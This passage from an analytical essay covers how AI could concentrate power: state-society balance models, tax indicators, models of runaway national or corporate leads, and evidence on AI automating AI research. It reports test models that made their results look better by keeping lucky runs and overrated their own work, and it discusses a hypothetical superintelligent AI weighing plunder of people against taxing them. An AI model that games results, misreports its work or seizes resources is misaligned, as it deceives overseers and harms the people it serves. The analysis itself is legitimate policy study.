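They use the model to explain why similar places developed differently. Switzerland and Montenegro were both mountainous, and their people lived partly by herding and often fought outside enemies. Montenegro's clans were strong enough to stop their ruling bishop from suppressing blood feuds. Swiss towns and peasants built a state themselves. In Prussia, a military state and its landowners dominated a much weaker society.

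The same change can help one country and harm another. Suppose AI adds 20 units to the strength of the state. In a country where the state had 60 units and society had 50, the gap grows from 10 to 30, both sides stop investing, and the state becomes despotic. In a country where the state had 40 and society had 65, the state was too weak. The change brings it within 5 units of society and starts the race between them. If AI adds 20 units to both sides, the gap stays the same.

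The model also predicts that despotic states end up less capable than states in the corridor, because nobody pushes them to improve. AI might weaken this advantage of free countries, since a despot could buy foreign software without first building a capable state.

Bullock and colleagues apply the idea to artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. They think it could push a country out of the corridor on either side. AI could help officials see more of what people do, but it could also help people create false identities and finances too complicated for officials to follow. Perfect enforcement could also be oppressive. In 2022, American regulators made Tesla recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs, but human drivers often do the same, and few would accept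 a fine every time.

The corridor is difficult to measure. Songhori (2026), in *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, had four AI models score the state and society in 12 countries decade by decade, then compared the scores with V-Dem, an index that relies on country experts. The models placed most countries roughly where Acemoglu and Robinson's book would. But for most countries, changes in the scores for state power barely correlated with changes in the expert index. This may be partly because the index measured only control of territory, which hardly changes in established states. Whatever the reason, it would be hard to tell from such scores whether a country was leaving the corridor.

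The model also treats society as a single player. AI might make a few companies much stronger and leave most citizens weaker. Society could then count as stronger in the model, even though companies that can resist a government do not necessarily protect anyone else from it.

### What to watch for

Tax revenue is one indication of how much a government needs its people. In 2024, individual income and payroll taxes brought in about 84% of US federal revenue, and corporate income tax about 11%, according to the Congressional Budget Office. Drago and Laine say the intelligence curse will be taking hold when state revenues look more like those of Norway, or of Saudi Arabia, which gets 75% of its revenue from oil. But Norway is still a democracy, so heavy reliance on oil revenue doesn't by itself show that people have lost power.

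A fall in taxes on labour could also support either fear. Suppose a government collects 80 from workers and 20 from companies, and automation cuts the amount from workers to 20. If taxes on AI companies raise the amount from companies to 120, the government becomes richer and needs workers less. If AI companies move their profits abroad and the amount from companies rises only to 30, total revenue falls by half, and the government may be too weak to govern well, as Hammond fears. Total revenue therefore matters as much as the share from labour.

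| What to watch | Rulers need people less if… | Governments are becoming too weak if… |
|---|---|---|
| Tax revenue | Labour's share falls while total revenue rises | Labour's share and total revenue both fall |
| Adoption of AI | Police, armies and ministries adopt it as fast as companies do | Officials fall years behind the companies they regulate |
| Use of force | Machines can carry out orders that soldiers would refuse | Private groups can defy the police |
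| Bargaining | Strikes and mass refusals stop changing policy | Companies ignore court rulings and pay no penalty |

A government may adopt AI faster in some offices than in others. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department whose AI system identified fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but officials were slow to act because they had no clear procedure. Chinese police, by contrast, bought more facial-recognition software within months of local unrest. A government could therefore become better at stopping protests while remaining bad at taxing companies.

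Tax figures would not help anyone foresee a coup, because a small group could seize power before AI had replaced many workers. It would be more useful to know who can give orders to military AI systems, whether anyone else can stop them, and whether independent inspectors have checked the systems for hidden loyalties.

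## Models of one company or country outgrowing the rest

A ruler who no longer needed his people would still have to deal with other states. Technical leads over other states have seldom lasted, because rivals buy, copy and improve whatever the leader invents. AI could be different if it can design better AI, because a company or country slightly ahead might use its AI to move further ahead, until its rivals hardly mattered. No past technology is a close guide, since even machine tools, which helped to make better machine tools, needed people to design them. The argument therefore depends mainly on models.

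### What a year's lead is worth

Suppose two companies' AIs improve along the same path, one a year behind the other. The ratio of the leader's ability to the follower's is then the factor by which the leader's ability grew over the past year. The table shows each AI's ability in arbitrary units.

| Year | Constant growth (leader : follower) | Ratio | Accelerating growth | Ratio | Slowing growth | Ratio |
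|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 : 1 | 2 | 2 : 1 | 2 | 2 : 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 : 2 | 2 | 6 : 2 | 3 | 3 : 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 8 : 4 | 2 | 24 : 6 | 4 | 4 : 3 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 16 : 8 | 2 | 120 : 24 | 5 | 5 : 4 | 1.25 |

The follower stays exactly a year behind throughout. With constant growth the ratio never changes, and it rises only if growth keeps accelerating.

If the leader's ability multiplies by *g* each year and the follower is *L* years behind, the leader's ability is *g*ᴸ times the follower's. Leaks reduce this ratio by shortening the lag.

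| Leader's growth in a year | One year behind | Six months behind | Three months behind | One month behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.06 |
| 5-fold | 5 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.14 |
| 100-fold | 100 | 10 | 3.2 | 1.5 |

Open-weight models have recently been three or four months behind the best closed ones on general tests. If ability doubles every year, a three-month lag means the leader's AI is about 20% more capable. If ability grows a hundredfold every year, the same lag means it is about three times as capable. The leader's advantage therefore widens only if growth accelerates faster than leaks shorten the lag.

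### Why growth might accelerate

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to speed up research because the supply of AI work is growing much faster than that of human work. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The computing power that developers use to train leading models has grown about 4.5-fold a year, and better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. Improvements made after the main training add roughly another threefold gain each year. Together, these have the same effect as increasing training computing power more than 30-fold a year.

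Suppose human researchers do 100 units of work a year and AI does 1, and that human work grows by 4% a year while AI work grows tenfold each year. Total effort grows by 13% in the first year, when AI still does little, by 83% in the second, and by more than 400% in the third. A long period in which AI barely matters could therefore end quite suddenly.

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They expect mathematics and computer science to advance faster than drug development, which needs slow experiments. Their argument concerns the pace of progress worldwide, which could increase without any company or country falling behind if they all sped up together.

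In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the research organization Forethought examined how such growth would affect the balance between countries. In its model, a country's growth rate rises with the size of its economy, because AI lets it turn output into more workers, who produce more output. Suppose one country has an output of 2 and initially grows at 10% a year, while another has an output of 1 and initially grows at 5%. If growth rates rise in proportion to output, the first country has an output of 4 after five years and the second has 1.33. After eight years they have 10 and 1.67, so the first country's lead has grown from twofold to sixfold. The formula gives the first country infinite output after ten years, so it can describe only a limited period before something slows growth.

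Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow everyone else. Countries that trade freely grow as one economy, so the largest trading bloc grows fastest. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world would outgrow it if those countries traded among themselves. Forethought therefore thinks a country or bloc would need to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. One country might reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would go from 25% to about 73%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

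### What could hold growth back

Most economists do not expect even human-level AI to speed up growth very much, as Forethought acknowledges. One reason is that when AI speeds up part of a job, the rest still takes as long as before. Suppose a research project takes 40 weeks of thinking and programming and 60 weeks of running experiments. AI that did the first part instantly would cut the project from 100 weeks to 60, and a smarter AI would save no more time unless it found a way to run fewer experiments. A field that used to double its results each year would then multiply them by about 3.2 each year. A one-year lead would grow from a twofold advantage to a 3.2-fold one and then stay there.

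A growth model from the policy research organization RAND, covering 2025 to 2045, is closer to this view. In it, AI agents raise annual economic growth by 3.8 percentage points. If that took a country's growth from 2% to 5.8%, a rival following the same path one year behind would be only about 5.5% poorer.

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, another RAND study, puts several of these forces into one model. A leading bloc has better AI than a following bloc and uses it more widely. Copying shrinks the gap in quality, and the gap in use shrinks as the leader's market fills up. But using AI widely generates experience that improves it, and better AI spreads faster. Without a hardware shortage or AI that directly speeds its own improvement, both gaps widen if:

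*learning from use* × *spread due to quality* > *fading of the quality gap* × *fading of the use gap*

Suppose both gaps would shrink by 20% a year on their own, so the right-hand side is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If each gap adds to the other at a rate of 10% a year, the left-hand side is 0.01 and the lead disappears. If the rate is 30%, the left-hand side is 0.09 and the lead grows. A lead can therefore widen even if ideas leak and AI cannot improve itself.

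Bottlenecks can also help the leader. A chip shortage limits how widely the leader can use its AI, but the leader can spend its extra income on more chips, so the shortage may hold back the follower more. In the model, slow investment mostly delays the outcome.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of a leader and a follower, with widely varying assumptions. In about a fifth, the two tended back towards equality. In about half, the leader had 100 times the follower's income within 20 years, and 96% of these cases included AI that speeds up its own improvement.

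These shares depend on which values Sytsma simulated, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew the strength of self-improvement evenly from a range in which five-eighths of the values were positive, so most simulations assumed self-improving AI from the start. Nearly four-fifths of those simulations reached the hundredfold gap, compared with about one in twenty of the rest. The result therefore depends mostly on whether AI can keep accelerating its own progress, which we can't learn from the model. Copying also gets no easier in the model as the gap grows. Sytsma notes that if it did, some of the endlessly growing gaps would level off, though perhaps at a very high level.

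### How much AI research AI does now

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In a post the same month on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that most people he meets at leading laboratories now program entirely through AI.

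The share of code is a poor measure of how much faster research goes, because research involves more than programming. Even instant programming would not make a 100-week project instant. The 26% is a better measure, and its rise in six months is striking, but it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. Anthropic said in June that AI could not yet design its own successor without human help, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*.

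*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI could make a research discovery from start to finish. Two models each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips, without internet access, to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Neither model had seen the researchers' paper, which describes a way for a model to learn from its own mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. The method from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 brought no improvement.

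Both models also made their results look better by repeating nearly identical runs and keeping the lucky ones. A laboratory that used such AI would have to check everything the AI reported, which would use up some of the time saved. The newer GPT-6 Astra scored higher, but it had probably seen the human paper in training. Even if it already knew the idea, it did not carry it out as well as the original paper did.

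Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026) reports that a Princeton team found similar weaknesses. The team gave a system built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of computing for each. The system ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck, but it settled on its hypotheses too early and rated its own work too highly. The researchers who wrote the papers scored its results 2 and 1 out of 6.

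Together, these tests cover three research problems, and the models they used are no longer the best. Owen and Bye think recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. The evidence fits AI that does most of the programming and a growing share of the research, but is still weak at finding new ideas and recognizing when an idea has failed.

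A lead can widen only if slightly better AI also does better research. There is some sign that it does. Prime Intellect, an AI company, set several models to improve a training process and found that they differed widely in how well they chose, ran and interpreted experiments, although none found a fundamentally new method. But no company has yet turned such a difference into a runaway lead. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top of Epoch AI's index of ability, which covers only released models, with Google close behind.

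### What rivals can do before a lead is decisive

Rivals can copy the leader's technology while the leader grows, and the leader's own businesses may help them. Forethought gives the example of American AI companies competing to advise German factories on building robots. The factories would make the robots in Germany, where those robots would then build more. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that make Americans richer.

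Forethought thinks a country could outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. An alliance of democracies might do this against authoritarian states by extending today's limits on chip exports. A small group that had seized power in a country might also do it, because the group could override companies that wanted to sell abroad. Concentration of power within a country could therefore make it easier for that country to outgrow the rest.

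Rivals can also steal the leader's secrets, though this might get harder. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AI systems did the research, because no human would know the important secrets. The commenter thought that even a small nation with a long enough head start could then outgrow everyone, as long as other countries didn't attack it or cut off its trade. That condition would be hard for a small nation to meet, because it would need to import chips and much else.

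Rivals could also defend themselves by forming an alliance. Suppose the leader has 40% of world output and two rivals have 35% and 25%. If the rivals trade with each other and exclude the leader, their bloc has 60% and should grow faster. The leader's best response is to offer one of them a better deal. That rival should hesitate, because the winning bloc could split again and leave it on the losing side. Forethought gives the example of 100 equal parties, in which 51 outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 outgrow the other 25. Forethought doubts that fear of a second split would always prevent the first, since a shared ideology might hold the bloc together, and a single large country could stop its own regions from breaking away.

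A rival with nuclear weapons can threaten the leader without matching its economy. The threat works only while enough of the rival's missiles could get through, so the rival has a reason to act before the leader develops a defence. It might demand inspections or a halt to some research, or try to sabotage data centres. These moves could preserve a balance of power, but they could also start a war over a lead that would have faded anyway.

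All these responses take time, and rivals must first notice that they are falling behind. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, warn that companies may increasingly keep their best systems for their own research, where neither competitors nor governments can see them. There might also be less time to make decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if the events of the last century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

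Sytsma modeled a late response in which strong controls on the leader's chips and supply chains began once the leader had five times the follower's income. The controls prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases when AI did not speed up its own improvement, but in 12% when it did. Starting the controls early raised the 12% to about 25%. The model omits alliances and any account of how a much poorer bloc could impose such controls on a richer one.

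A single company would find it harder than a country to outgrow the rest of the world. Forethought imagines a company with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital, against about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion after nine months. But Forethought estimates that capital would double only once a year just after human-level AI, and at that rate the company would need almost nine years to pass $400 trillion. Forethought later added that doubling could be faster if AI had first improved itself a great deal. The company would also need its own government not to intervene, although that government would have courts, police and strong reasons to do so.

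### Two views from OpenAI

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, wrote in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026) that concentration of power may be the most serious long-run category of AI risk. He wants a balance in which no actor or small group can dominate the rest. But he opposes the most radical decentralization, because a world where any malicious person could easily harm thousands would also be unbalanced.

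In *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI and Harvard, fears that concentration could be the default path, since better AI has required ever more computing power. He thinks people can still choose otherwise, and doubts that a centralized project would lead to a decentralized future. He does not think safety justifies leaving AI to the government and a few laboratories.

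Ball and Barak both say their views are personal, but both have an interest in the subject. A world with several strong AI companies, and some limits on what everyone else can do, would suit OpenAI. Ball's position fits that interest more closely than Barak's does, because Barak regrets that the United States is falling behind in open-weight models, which compete with OpenAI's products. Neither essay estimates how likely one company or country is to dominate.

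### When a dominant agent would hold back

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, asks what would happen if one agent became too strong for anyone to punish. In the model, this agent is an AI far more capable than people. It does not care about their welfare but wants something they produce, such as zinc. Like Olson's settled bandit, it may gain more by taxing people than by taking everything.

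Suppose the AI can seize 100 units of zinc this year, after which people have little reason to mine and it gets only 10 a year. Or it can take 40 every year and leave people enough to keep working. Let δ be what one unit next year is worth to the AI today. Taxing is at least as good as seizing everything if:

δ × (100 − 10) ≥ 100 − 40

This holds if δ is at least 0.67. Thompson expects an AI to be patient, because it can copy itself and doesn't have to die. He warns that designing AI systems to care only about the near future, as some safety researchers have proposed, could make a powerful AI more likely to plunder. The same inequality applies if people can flee to a rival AI, since the AI that plundered them would then lose their future output.

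The result depends most on the 10 that the AI gets each year after it has taken everything. If the AI could mine some of the zinc with its own machines and got 30 instead, δ would have to be at least 0.86 for taxing to be worthwhile. If it got more than 40, taxing would not be worthwhile however patient the AI was. The argument for restraint is therefore weakest where AI can replace human workers.

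Thompson replies that even a far more capable AI might leave mining to people, because its time would have more valuable uses. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it explains why a surgeon who types quickly still hires a typist. But people use land, energy and food. If the AI could get more value from that land and energy than from the zinc people gave it, it would gain by taking the land and energy, even though people could still do useful work.

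In Thompson's bleakest case, an AI deals with people only once, so it has no reason to protect their future output. People could respond by producing only what they need to live, which would leave little to steal, and making more only if the AI paid in advance. If ignoring people is worth 30 to the AI and the zinc they would supply is worth 50, the AI would pay in advance as long as it values zinc delivered later at 60% or more of zinc today. But humanity is a single player in the model, while in reality billions of people would have to limit their output together. The model also assumes that the AI can take what people have made but can't force them to make more.

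A company or government that had outgrown all others would face the same choice as a dominant AI, though its leaders might also feel some loyalty to the people under them. If it chose to tax them, it alone would set the rate, and they would keep their share only as long as this benefited the company or government.
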